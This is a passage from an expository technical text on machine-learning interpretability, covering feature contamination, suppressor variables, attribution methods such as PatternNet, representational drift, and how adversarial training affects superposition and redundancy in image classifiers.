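| Background b | Output when c = 1 | Output when c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

The output has the right sign for every b between 0 and 1, so removing the background's influence would do little to reduce the training error. But if new conditions bring b down to −1, both neurons are inactive and the output is 0 for either class. The network can then no longer tell the classes apart, even though the core feature is as clear as before.

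At the input (1, 0.5), with a baseline of (0, 0), ablation gives the background a share of 0.5, integrated gradients 0.5 and the Shapley value 0.25. At (−1, 0.5), all three shares are negative. The background therefore appears to support whichever answer the core feature indicates. This describes the function accurately, because b amplifies the output in both directions, but the background does not help to tell the classes apart.

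Zhang and colleagues prove that training produces this kind of network. With high probability, a sizeable fraction of the neurons become one-sided and acquire substantial weight on both core and background features. The error then falls almost to zero on data like the training data, but remains large when the background strengths lie between −1 and 0. This happens even with weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks the weights at every step. With linear units instead of ReLUs, each background weight stays about as small as it was at random initialization.

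The theorem has demanding conditions. There must be many features of both kinds, and the input must have more dimensions than roughly the square of the number of features. Training must take tiny steps, each based on a very large batch of examples. The layer also has at least about as many neurons as there are features, so the cause is not the shortage of neurons that leads to superposition.

Simulations suggest that the effect does not depend on all of these details. With 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 neurons, ReLU networks accumulated background weight and linear ones did not. The effect also appeared with three smoother activation functions, with trainable outgoing weights, with a different training algorithm, and in a network trained to output the strengths of the core features instead of a class.

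### Evidence from deep networks

That last simulation imitates an experiment on real images. Zhang and colleagues started with networks that perform well on unfamiliar images, mostly versions of CLIP, which was trained on a large, varied collection of captioned images. For each of these teacher networks, they trained a student with the same architecture but random starting weights to reproduce the teacher's representation of every training image. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar data.

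Across six pretrained models and eight datasets, the students were more robust than ordinary networks but less robust than their teachers. On the five test sets based on ImageNet, their average score was about halfway between those of the ordinary networks and the teachers. One student classified 69.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, close to its teacher's 70.4%. But on the unfamiliar pictures, which included sketches and unusual views of objects, the student averaged 31.6% and the teacher 39.4%.

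Feature contamination is only one possible explanation for this. On two of the remaining datasets, the student was already much worse than its teacher on familiar data (78% against 87% on one of them), so it may have been a poor copy. Even a student that copies its teacher perfectly on the training images can behave differently on other images, like the models f_c in the discussion of copied inputs.

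A test with coloured borders is closer to the theory. The researchers added a brick-red border that gave no clue to the class to the CIFAR-10 pictures, and trained a network on them. They then generated images of the patterns that its late filters respond to. These images differed clearly in colour from those for a network trained on the original pictures. Both networks were trained adversarially, so adversarial training does not always prevent networks from learning such patterns. But the evidence is only visual, and it does not show how much the red affected the output.

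Zhang and colleagues also looked at heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a method that combines the activity of a layer's channels with the gradients of the class score. For one student, the heat on the main object faded when they changed only the picture's style. They suggest that the change reduced the activity of neurons that respond to both the object and its surroundings. Likewise, in the two-neuron network, moving b from 0.5 to −0.5 while c stays at 1 reduces the ablation effect of c from 1.5 to 0.5. So a weaker attribution to an object does not always mean that the object has become less distinct.

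Their evidence for one-sided neurons in deep networks is mixed. Trained networks did have neurons that were active mainly for a few classes, but the later blocks of one architecture and all the blocks of another showed a similar imbalance before training.

### A digit that should not matter

Another way to look for useless patterns is to give a network an input that is half irrelevant. *H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi et al., 2025) placed two handwritten digits side by side and trained a small network to name the left one. The network's accuracy was 96.86% on the original images but fell to 31.76% after changes to the right half alone, chosen to cause as many errors as possible. A network trained with the paper's own method, also called H-SPLID, scored 97.14% on the original images and 87.46% under the same kind of attack.

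The first network was highly accurate on unaltered images, so ordinary right-hand digits rarely led it to a wrong answer. The attack shows that its output still depends on the right half. The attack could change any pixel there from black to white, so the altered half may not have looked like a digit. The attack tested the network far outside its training conditions, much as b = −1 does in the two-neuron example.

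Feature contamination is only one possible cause. Another is that the network was convolutional. It applied the same filters at every position, so a filter that detected strokes in the left digit also responded to strokes in the right one. Later layers had to learn to discount those responses, and the training data contained only ordinary digits.

H-SPLID divides the last hidden layer into a "salient" part, which the classifier uses, and a remainder, which it doesn't. The network learns a mask during training that assigns units to the two parts. One pair of penalties pulls the salient representations of each class together and pulls the remainders of all examples towards a common centre. Another pair reduces the statistical dependence between the input and the salient part, and between the answer and the remainder. Under assumptions about the data and the network, Miklautz and colleagues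 prove an upper limit on the average change in output that a small change to the input can cause. The limit grows with the dependence between the input and the salient part, and with the square root of the number of salient units.

Another test of H-SPLID used photographs of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras. A weak attack on the pixels outside the animal reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 98.1% to 34.4%, while the H-SPLID network fell from 97.9% to 57.5%. In a separate comparison, using only one of the two pairs of penalties gave about 43% accuracy under this attack.

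H-SPLID may make the network less sensitive to the whole picture, not just the scenery. It had about the same advantage, 58.9% against 34.2%, when a slightly weaker attack covered the whole picture, animal included. More specific evidence that the network learns to ignore scenery comes from ImageNet pictures in which the objects had been pasted onto scenery from randomly chosen classes. An ordinary network's accuracy dropped by 22.8 points on these pictures, from 74.0% to 51.2%, while H-SPLID's dropped by 17.2 points, from 76.7% to 59.5%.

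Scenery in photographs is often informative, however, because bears and giraffes live in different places. A background feature has to be independent of the answer, so informative scenery is not one, even though it is background in the everyday sense. The right-hand digit is a background feature because it is independent of the answer. Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate an object from its surroundings if the two always occur together.

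### What training weakens but does not erase

A network can also contain a pattern that it never learned. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to classify generated images by shape, texture or colour, while the other two properties varied independently. Before and after training, they fitted linear probes to the upper layers to test which of the three properties the probes could decode.

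All three properties were readable well above chance in networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. Training made the relevant property easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable, and made the other two harder to read. But both remained readable above chance, so a successful probe may be detecting information that passed through the network even before training.

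This seems to conflict with feature contamination, in which training adds irrelevant patterns instead of weakening them, but the two studies measure different things. Zhang and colleagues measure how much weight individual neurons give to a background feature, while Hermann and Lampinen measure how easily a linear probe can separate a property from everything else in a layer. A property could gain weight in many neurons and still become harder to separate if those neurons mix it with other properties.

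Networks can also neglect patterns that predict the answer. When colour and shape both predicted the class perfectly, colour was almost perfectly readable after training, but shape was much less so. In some layers, shape was even harder to read than in the untrained network. When shape and texture both predicted the class, shape was more readable after training. In both cases, the networks favoured the property that was easier to read before training. This may also explain why a model uses one of two equally informative inputs and ignores the other.

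Networks can even rely more on an easy pattern than on a harder one that predicts the answer more reliably. In another experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 bits. Half of the bits contained an easy pattern, which a weighted sum can detect, and the other half contained a hard one, which requires an exclusive-or. The networks already relied more on the easy pattern when it matched the answer 80% of the time, although the hard pattern matched it 90% of the time.

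Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance by testing the networks on data in which only one pattern still predicted the answer, then compared the results with probes of the last hidden layer. The probes could read the easy pattern fairly well even when it matched the answer only half the time, which made it useless. They could reliably read the hard pattern only in networks that used it, so a successful probe was good evidence of use for the hard pattern but not for the easy one. Probes could also read single bits from an irrelevant half of the input with about 80% accuracy.

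### Ignored inputs that change the representation

A pattern that has no effect on the output can still affect how the network changes during further training. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) reports that inputs a network has learned to ignore can cause representational drift, a gradual change in the network's internal representations while its performance stays the same.

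The simplest example is a single layer, y = Wx, trained by a method called Oja's rule. It learns to pass on the directions in which its inputs vary most and to block the rest. Call the part of an input that it passes on x∥ and the part that it blocks x⊥. Once the layer has learned its task, each new input changes the weights by

ΔW = η W x∥ x⊥ᵀ

where η is the size of a learning step. Nothing changes if either part is zero. If both are present, the blocked part disturbs the weights that handle the relevant part. Later inputs pull the layer back to a solution, but not necessarily to the same one, because any rotation of the outputs serves equally well. Many small disturbances therefore turn the representation gradually.

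For n inputs and m outputs, where the relevant directions have a variance of 1 and the blocked ones a small variance λ, the rate of drift is approximately

η³ λ² (m − 1)(n − m) / 8

Doubling the variance of the irrelevant inputs thus makes the drift four times as fast, and adding irrelevant dimensions also speeds it up. Pashakhanloo found that irrelevant inputs also increase drift in two kinds of linear network trained by gradient descent. The derivations cover only linear networks, but a simulation of a small nonlinear one gave a similar result. This kind of drift occurs only while the network is still learning.

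Drift can alter attributions to units while leaving attributions to inputs as they were. Suppose that a is relevant, b is irrelevant, and two hidden units represent them after a rotation by an angle θ:

h₁ = a cos θ − b sin θ

h₂ = a sin θ + b cos θ

If the outgoing weights turn as well, the output is h₁ cos θ + h₂ sin θ, which equals a for every θ. When a is 1 and b is 0, the first unit contributes cos² θ and the second sin² θ. The first unit therefore supplies the whole output at θ = 0, each unit supplies half at 45°, and the second supplies all of it at 90°. A researcher who labelled the first unit as the source of the answer would have to revise that label, even though the network's behaviour had not changed.

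### Readable and used are different properties

In this rotating network, a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ always recovers b exactly, even though the output does not depend on b. Something similar may happen in large networks. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with two CLIP networks on pictures of the same kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained classifiers on the first three styles and tested them on sketches. They also trained linear probes to identify the style, which is irrelevant to the kind of object.

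| Network | Accuracy on sketches | Errors in identifying the style |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 76.5% | 1.02% |
| smaller CLIP network | 85.7% | 0.19% |
| larger CLIP network | 91.6% | 0.06% |

The networks that handled the unfamiliar style best were also those in which the style was easiest to read. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that varied training data give irrelevant features their own directions, which a later classifier can ignore, rather than removing them. Three networks that differ in many other respects are too few to establish this, but they do show that an irrelevant feature can be easy to read in a robust network.

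Conversely, a pattern can have no effect on the output in training but matter later. If we limit the two-neuron network's output to the range from −1 to 1, the output equals c for every training input, whatever the background is. At (1, 0.5), the gradient, ablation and the Shapley value with a zero baseline all give b a share of 0. Yet if b falls to −1, the output drops from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients give c a share of ⅔ and b a share of ⅓ at the same input. b receives a share because the path from the baseline passes through points where c is small and the output has not yet reached its limit, so the background still affects it. The ⅓ is misleading as an account of what affected the output under ordinary conditions. It is a useful warning for someone worried about unfamiliar conditions, although it does not show which change in b would do the damage.

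Anyone who claims that a pattern does or does not contribute therefore needs to specify the kind of contribution and the conditions. A probe can show that a network contains information about the right-hand digit. Replacing that digit with other ordinary digits tests whether the output depends on it in normal use. An attack tests whether any permitted change to those pixels can alter the answer, including changes that would never occur by chance. A network can pass the test with ordinary digits and fail the attack, as the accuracies of 96.86% and 31.76% suggest.

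## Inputs that cancel noise without predicting the answer

A suppressor variable is unrelated to the answer by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another input. Suppose a blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level is higher in one sex than in the other. If the disease is equally common in both sexes, a patient's sex alone doesn't help predict whether the patient is ill. But sex is a suppressor variable, because a model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex will diagnose the disease more accurately than one that sees only the marker. The example comes from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021).

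The smallest case has two inputs:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

Here z is the answer, which is 1 or −1 equally often, and d is noise that is independent of z. The best model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂, because the noise cancels and leaves z.

Suppose that d is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. A model given only x₂ has to guess, and is right half the time. A model given only x₁ is right only two thirds of the time, because x₁ = 1 could mean either z = 1 with no noise or z = −1 with a noise of 2. A model given both inputs is always right. x₁ alone provides ⅓ of a bit about the answer, x₂ alone provides nothing, and the two together provide 1 bit, so the other ⅔ of a bit is synergistic.

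### What the formulas report

Suppose the answer is −1 and the noise is 2. The input is then (1, 2) and the output is −1. The baseline is (0, 0), which is also the average input.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Ablation | 1 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | −2 |
| Shapley value, interventional | 1 | −2 |
| Shapley value, observational | −½ | −½ |

Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from −1 to 1, so ablation gives x₂ a share of −2. Integrated gradients and the interventional Shapley value give the same shares because the model is additive. A reader would take x₂ as the main evidence for the answer −1 and x₁ as evidence against it, although only x₁ is related to the answer.

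The observational Shapley value, which is supposed to reflect the data, also credits x₂. The expected output stays at 0 if we know only that x₁ is 1 or only that x₂ is 2. It falls to −1 if we know both, so each input gets half of the change.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a more general case, in which the two inputs contain correlated Gaussian noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best model's weight on the suppressor is −c·s₁/s₂ times its weight on the informative input. If c is −0.8 and the variances s₁² and s₂² are 1 and 0.15, the suppressor's weight is about twice the informative input's, so keeping only the highest-ranked inputs would not remove the suppressor.

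Researchers often check an attribution method by ablating the inputs it ranks highest and measuring how much worse the model gets. Wilming and colleagues show that this test counts credit given to suppressors as correct. In the small example, setting x₂ to zero raises the average squared error from 0 to 8/3, and shuffling its values across examples raises it to 16/3.

### Weights and patterns

A linear model's weights show how to extract the answer from the inputs, but they don't show which inputs contain it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues made this point in a 2014 paper on brain imaging, and proposed looking at the pattern instead. An input's entry in the pattern is the average amount by which that input changes when the model's output rises by 1:

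aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

In the example, x₁ rises by 1 on average and x₂ doesn't change, so the pattern is (1, 0) while the weights are (1, −1). The difference becomes clearer when the data change:

| Data | Weights of the best model | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| x₁ = z + d, x₂ = ½d | 1, −2 | 1, 0 |
| x₁ = 2z + d, x₂ = d | ½, −½ | 2, 0 |

If x₂ picks up the noise only half as strongly, the model has to double its weight on x₂ to cancel the same noise. If the answer appears twice as strongly in x₁, both weights shrink but their ratio stays the same. As Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, the noise therefore determines the ratio of the weights here. When each input has independent noise of equal strength, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the best weights are proportional to the pattern.

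### Signal and distractor in a network

Kindermans and colleagues apply the same idea to every neuron in a network. They divide a neuron's input into a signal, which varies with the neuron's output, and a distractor, which the weights cancel. For the input (1, 2), the signal is the pattern times the output, and the distractor is the noise of 2 that both inputs share:

(1, 2) = (−1, 0) + (2, 2)

Multiplying each part by the weights (1, −1) gives

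(1, −2) = (−1, 0) + (2, −2)

The left side is gradient × input. On the right, the distractor adds 2 through x₁ and subtracts 2 through x₂. These contributions cancel, so the distractor has no effect on the output, but it appears in both shares and reverses the sign of x₁'s share.

In a real network, nobody knows the signal in advance, and the weights don't determine it. For instance, (0, 1) also produces the output −1 when multiplied by the weights and summed. Kindermans and colleagues therefore require that, after subtracting the estimated signal, no weighted sum of what remains correlates with the neuron's output y. If the estimated signal is a·y, this means

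Cov(x, y) = Cov(a·y, y) = a·Var(y)

and so a = Cov(x, y) / Var(y), which is the 2014 formula. The alternative (0, 1) fails the requirement because x₁ would remain unchanged, and x₁ still contains z.

The weights of a neuron with a ReLU need to cancel the noise only for inputs that activate it. Kindermans and colleagues estimate a separate pattern for those inputs:

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w · (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]))

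E₊ is the average over inputs for which y is positive, E is the average over all inputs, and w is the list of weights. In the small example this again gives (1, 0).

PatternNet and PatternAttribution both work backwards through the network layer by layer, like a gradient calculation. PatternNet uses a₊ in place of each neuron's weights to estimate the signal in the input. PatternAttribution instead multiplies each weight by the matching entry of a₊ to calculate each input's contribution to the output. With x₁ = 2z + d, x₂ = d and an output of −1, PatternNet would give (−2, 0) and PatternAttribution (−1, 0).

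"Learning how to explain neural networks: PatternNet and PatternAttribution" tested these ideas on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In the higher layers, signals estimated from the weights did little better than random directions at removing the correlation with a neuron's output, while signals estimated from patterns did much better. This suggests that many weights in real networks cancel noise. Another test replaced patches of an image with their average colour, starting with the patches that PatternAttribution ranked highest. The network's confidence fell faster than with any other ranking tested. But ablation tests like this one also reward methods for crediting suppressors, so the result can't show that PatternAttribution excluded them.

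### Tests with a known answer

To test for suppressors directly, Wilming and colleagues generated images in which they knew which pixels were related to the class. Each image had 8 × 8 pixels and was a weighted sum of three parts:

- a signal in the upper left and lower left corners, whose sign depended on the class
- a distractor in the upper left and upper right corners, whose strength was random
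- correlated noise over the whole image

Nothing in the right half of the image was related to the class, so any credit assigned there was a false positive. Linear classifiers were trained on 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost always right.

They then measured how often each attribution method ranked a randomly chosen informative pixel above a randomly chosen uninformative one. Guessing would score 50%. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input, and two methods that shuffle a pixel's values across images levelled off at about 60%. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. The linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 100% at the highest signal strength. The shuffling methods and relevance propagation even assigned less importance to the lower left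 corner, which contained signal but no distractor, than to the upper right corner, which contained a distractor but no signal.

Patterns were almost guaranteed to score well, because in linear data the pattern estimates the same map used as the correct answer in the test. The heat maps that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced for a single image closely matched their average maps and hardly resembled the image, so they may have mostly reflected the training data as a whole. Wilming and colleagues don't claim that suppressors cause errors this large in practice, and they consider the size of such errors hard to estimate.

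### Suppressors in nonlinear models

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) report in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that PatternNet and PatternAttribution performed poorly on a later benchmark with nonlinear tasks. Their method, PatternLocal, uses LIME, SHAP or the gradient to approximate the model near one input with a linear model. It then computes that linear model's pattern from the training examples near the input.

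They illustrate it with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the answer is the sign of s₁ × s₂. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The slope of this product is s₂ in x₁, s₁ in x₂ and s₁ − s₂ in x₃, so the gradient nearly always credits the suppressor x₃. The covariance of x₃ with the local linear model is

Var(d) × (s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂)) = 0

and PatternLocal gives x₃ no credit.

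But this calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood of one data point, the three inputs would be nearly uncorrelated and vary equally, so the pattern would revert to the slopes and x₃ would regain its credit. The neighbourhood has to be small enough for the linear approximation to hold, but large enough to show which inputs share noise. Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently beat other methods on the benchmark, but they tuned every method's settings on images with known correct maps, which users with real data don't have.

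### Whether a suppressor deserves credit

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an attribution method should credit an input only if that input, on its own, is statistically associated with the answer. They reason from how people use attributions. A doctor who sees that a model relies on sex may conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Another doctor, who knows that it doesn't, may reject the model even though it is accurate.

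An auditor may similarly suspect discrimination if a hiring model depends on a protected attribute, even though the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence. In the small example, the output equals z whatever the value of x₂. If the auditor deleted x₂ and kept the weight on x₁, the output would become z + d and vary with the noise. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark in an image can get substantial credit because the model is removing its effect, and that attributions alone can't distinguish this from a model that uses the watermark as a shortcut to the answer.

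The obvious objection to giving x₂ zero credit is that the model depends on it. The inputs (1, 2) and (1, 0) differ only in x₂, but the outputs are −1 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets some credit. A pattern violates this requirement because it gives x₂ zero. Janzing and colleagues argue, for copied inputs, that attribution concerns the causal effect of a program's inputs, and this view also implies credit for x₂. Haufe and colleagues accept such requirements as sanity checks but deny that meeting them makes an explanation correct or useful. They also agree that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones.

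The rule has a more serious problem with the exclusive-or. It denies credit to both bits, because neither is associated with the answer by itself. The same is true of all three inputs in the example for PatternLocal, yet PatternLocal credits x₁ and x₂, as most people would want.

Data alone cannot always show whether an input is a suppressor or one of two causes combined by exclusive-or. Suppose that z and d are independent coin tosses, x₁ is the exclusive-or of z and d, and x₂ is d. Then x₂ is noise that a model has to remove from x₁. But the three bits would have the same joint distribution if x₁ and x₂ were independent coin tosses and their exclusive-or determined z. Deciding whether x₂ is noise or a cause therefore requires knowing how the data arose. This supports the broader claim by Haufe and colleagues that nobody can interpret a model without such knowledge, but their statistical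 rule isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

As with copied inputs, which answer is more useful depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose an engineer asks what the model will do if x₂ changes from 2 to 0. If the sensor for x₂ has failed, x₁ stays at 1 and the output rises from −1 to 1. The share of −2 predicts this change, and a share of zero does not. If the noise itself has stopped, x₁ also falls by 2 and the output stays at −1, as a share of zero predicts. The weights also predict this if the engineer knows that both inputs will fall, because the two effects cancel. The weights therefore give the right prediction in both cases, while the pattern does so only in the second.

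The pattern is better than the weights for finding which measurements are related to the disease, because x₂ has a nonzero weight even though it is unrelated. But the pattern can still mislead a scientist who is deciding what to measure. Dropping x₂ because its pattern value is zero would reduce the best possible accuracy from 100% to 67%. The pattern also doesn't show which inputs the model uses, because an unused copy of an informative input varies with the output and so has a nonzero value.

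Reporting both the attribution of each input and its association with the answer would help all of these users. A large attribution without any association suggests a suppressor, but it could also come from a background pattern that the network learned for no benefit. Retraining without the input can help distinguish the two, since accuracy should fall if the input was cancelling noise and stay about the same if it was useless.

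## Does adversarial training make representations less redundant?

Retraining a network without an input can expose one useless pattern at a time. Adversarial training affects all of them at once, because it alters the training inputs so that some patterns stop being reliable. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, write its objective as a minimum over a maximum, which in simplified form is

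min_w E[ max_δ loss(x + δ, y; w) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here w stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the highest error that an alteration δ of size at most ε can cause. Software usually approximates it by taking several small steps along the gradient of the error with respect to the input. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered examples. Researchers measure the size of δ either as its overall length or as the largest change to any one input value.

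Some studies have found less redundancy in adversarially trained networks and others have found more, partly because they measure different things.

### Altered inputs and missing units

A network can also be robust to damage, which means that it keeps working when some of its units fail. Dropout trains for this by silencing random units at every step:

min_w E[ average over m of loss(x, y; w, m) ]

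where m is a random list of units to silence. Dropout leaves the input intact and disturbs the units at random. Adversarial training leaves the units intact and looks for the worst alteration of the input.

Exact copies of a unit protect a network against dropout but not against an altered input. Suppose dropout silences each unit half of the time. A signal carried by one unit is lost half of the time, but a signal carried by four units is lost only about 6% of the time, so dropout rewards duplication. If an attacker instead changes the input x by δ, each of four units that relay x changes by δ, and so does their average. If adversarially trained networks contain more exact copies, the reason must therefore be something other than protection against the attack.

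### A hundred weak inputs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple model to show what adversarial training rewards. The correct answer, y, is either 1 or −1. One strong input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the many weak inputs, say a hundred, is a random number with mean 0.3y and variance 1.

A single weak input has the same sign as the answer 62% of the time. The average of all hundred has the same mean, 0.3y, but a standard deviation of only 1/√100 = 0.1. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

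If an attacker shifts every input by 0.6 against the answer, the mean of the weak inputs becomes −0.3y, and their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong input moves from 1 to 0.4 or from −1 to −0.4, so it keeps its sign.

| Condition | Average of the weak inputs | Strong input alone |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary data | 99.9% | 95% |
| every input shifted by 0.6 against the answer | 0.1% | 95% |
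| half of the weak inputs missing | 98.3% | 95% |
| strong input missing | 99.9% | 50% |

The weak inputs are redundant in the data, because a classifier that averages them can lose half of them and still be more accurate than one that uses only the strong input. Training that deleted inputs at random would favour the averaging classifier. Adversarial training instead narrows what the model relies on from a hundred inputs to the strong one, even though this lowers accuracy on ordinary data from 99.9% to 95%.

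The weak inputs are examples of non-robust features, patterns that predict the answer on ordinary data but that a small alteration can reverse or destroy. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that real networks use such patterns. They altered each training image slightly so that a network would assign it to a different class, and labelled it with that class. Nearly all the labels would have looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images did much better than guessing on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary images.

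A network that relies on fewer patterns is harmed more by a large change to one of them. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* reports that robust image networks depend more on colour than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 pictures with every pixel set to the picture's average colour, three robust networks were right 16% to 18% of the time, compared with 8% for an ordinary network and 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, adding a coloured border five pixels wide lowered the accuracy of robust networks more than twice as much as that of ordinary ones.

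The model of Tsipras and colleagues has no hidden units, so it can't show whether robust representations are redundant. A network that relies only on the strong input could represent it with one hidden unit or with fifty.

### Purer neurons and less accessible information

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study the hidden units of a network with one hidden layer, where each input contains a few features out of a large number. After ordinary training, a neuron's weights mostly match one feature or a few, but also include small amounts of very many others. They call this remainder a dense mixture and prove that adversarial training removes much of it, a process they call purification.

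An example with made-up numbers shows why the mixture matters. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.05 on each of 10,000 others, and the features' directions are all at right angles. An ordinary input contains four of the others at strength 1, which changes the neuron's input by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. An attacker can instead add all 10,000 at strength 0.002. This alteration has a length of only 0.2, but it changes the neuron's input by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 1. If the neuron responded only to its own feature, an alteration of the same length could change its input by at most 0.2.

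Feature contamination also gives neurons unnecessary weights, but for patterns that are independent of the answer. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with red borders suggests that purification is not guaranteed to remove them.

Terzi and colleagues describe the effect of adversarial training in terms of information. They start with how sensitive a representation is to small changes of the input in each direction. If ε is small, the worst alteration changes the representation by about

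(ε²/2) × (largest sensitivity)

where they measure the change by how far apart the distributions of the representation are before and after. Random noise of the same size changes it by only about

(ε²/2) × (average sensitivity)

If the sensitivity is 1 in one of a hundred directions and 0 in the others, the largest sensitivity is 1 and the average is 0.01. Adversarial training therefore penalises a sensitivity that training with random noise would hardly affect.

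Lower sensitivity reduces effective information, Terzi and colleagues' term for the information about the input that remains in the representation when noise like that of training disturbs the weights. Yet they also found that the representations of robust networks are almost invertible. They adjusted a random image until its representation matched that of a photograph, and the result was a recognisable copy of the photograph. This worked even for kinds of image that were absent from the training data.

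Their explanation is that the details remain in the representation but in a form the classifier can't use. Another experiment in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* supports this. The researchers kept the hidden layers of robust networks fixed and retrained only the last layer, on unaltered images.

| Network and strength of adversarial training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
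|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 3, original last layer | 59.3% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 3, retrained last layer | 67.7% | 8.7% |
| ImageNet, ε = 3, original last layer | 62.8% | 38.9% |
| ImageNet, ε = 3, retrained last layer | 64.1% | 34.5% |

The ImageNet network is a ResNet50, and the CIFAR-10 network is a smaller ResNet18. The retrained last layers were more accurate and less robust than the originals, so the hidden layers must still have contained non-robust features that the original last layers mostly ignored. The researchers suggest these features might be left over from early in training, when the attacks were still too weak to discourage them.

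Neither result measures duplication. A purified neuron may be one of many identical neurons, and ten exact copies of a number contain no more information about the input than one copy.

### Fewer features in the same space

Studies of superposition provide more direct evidence. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can exploit the interference between overlapping features. If fifty features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, activating each of them at 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target's readout. On ordinary inputs, only a few of them would be active, and a threshold could remove their effect.

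Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When features were rarer, the networks represented more of them and were generally more vulnerable to attack, though vulnerability dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs. They then trained the networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, with attacks a tenth as long as the average input. These networks represented fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

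Nobody has a list of the true features of a large network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity at four depths, with a fixed number of active features, such as 8, 16 or 32. The autoencoders had smaller reconstruction errors on more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

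Duplicate channels could also lower the reconstruction error. Suppose that one layer has 12 channels, each with its own feature, and another has 12 channels but only four features, each copied to three channels. Neither layer has superposition. An autoencoder limited to four active features can reconstruct the second layer perfectly, but it will miss part of the first whenever more than four features are present. The lower error is consistent with fewer active features, but it could come with less superposition, more duplication or both.

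*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses the same kind of toy network to find out which features adversarial training removes. Of the network's 100 features, 30 have values of up to 6 and represent robust features, while the other 70 have values of at most 0.2 and represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 non-robust features at each of four levels of sparsity, while ordinary training removed none at the two highest levels.

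The clean result depends heavily on the chosen numbers. The attack was again a tenth as long as the average input, giving it a length of at least about 0.9 for these data. That is more than four times the largest value a weak feature can have, so an attacker could erase a weak feature or create one from nothing. The strong features were usually present at values above 4.6. Unlike Tsipras and colleagues' weak inputs, the weak features did not together predict an answer, because the network's task was to reproduce its input. The study also left out levels of sparsity at which both kinds of training removed most features or none. It therefore shows one way robustness can reduce superposition, but not how common this is.

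### Random subsets of neurons

Research on whole layers of large image networks seems to show the opposite. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, asked how many neurons of a layer a new task needs if someone picks them at random. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, and trained a linear classifier on that subset for another task. Their measure of diffused redundancy is

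DR = 1 − k/n

where n is the number of neurons in the layer. k is the smallest number for which random subsets of k neurons reach, on average, a chosen fraction of the full layer's accuracy.

In an ordinary ResNet50, the last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons. Using a random 20% of them gave accuracy within 5% of the full layer's on CIFAR-10. Reaching 90% of the full layer's accuracy took about 10% of the layer's neurons on CIFAR-10, but 80% on a task with 102 kinds of flower. So the same layer can be much more redundant for one task than for another.

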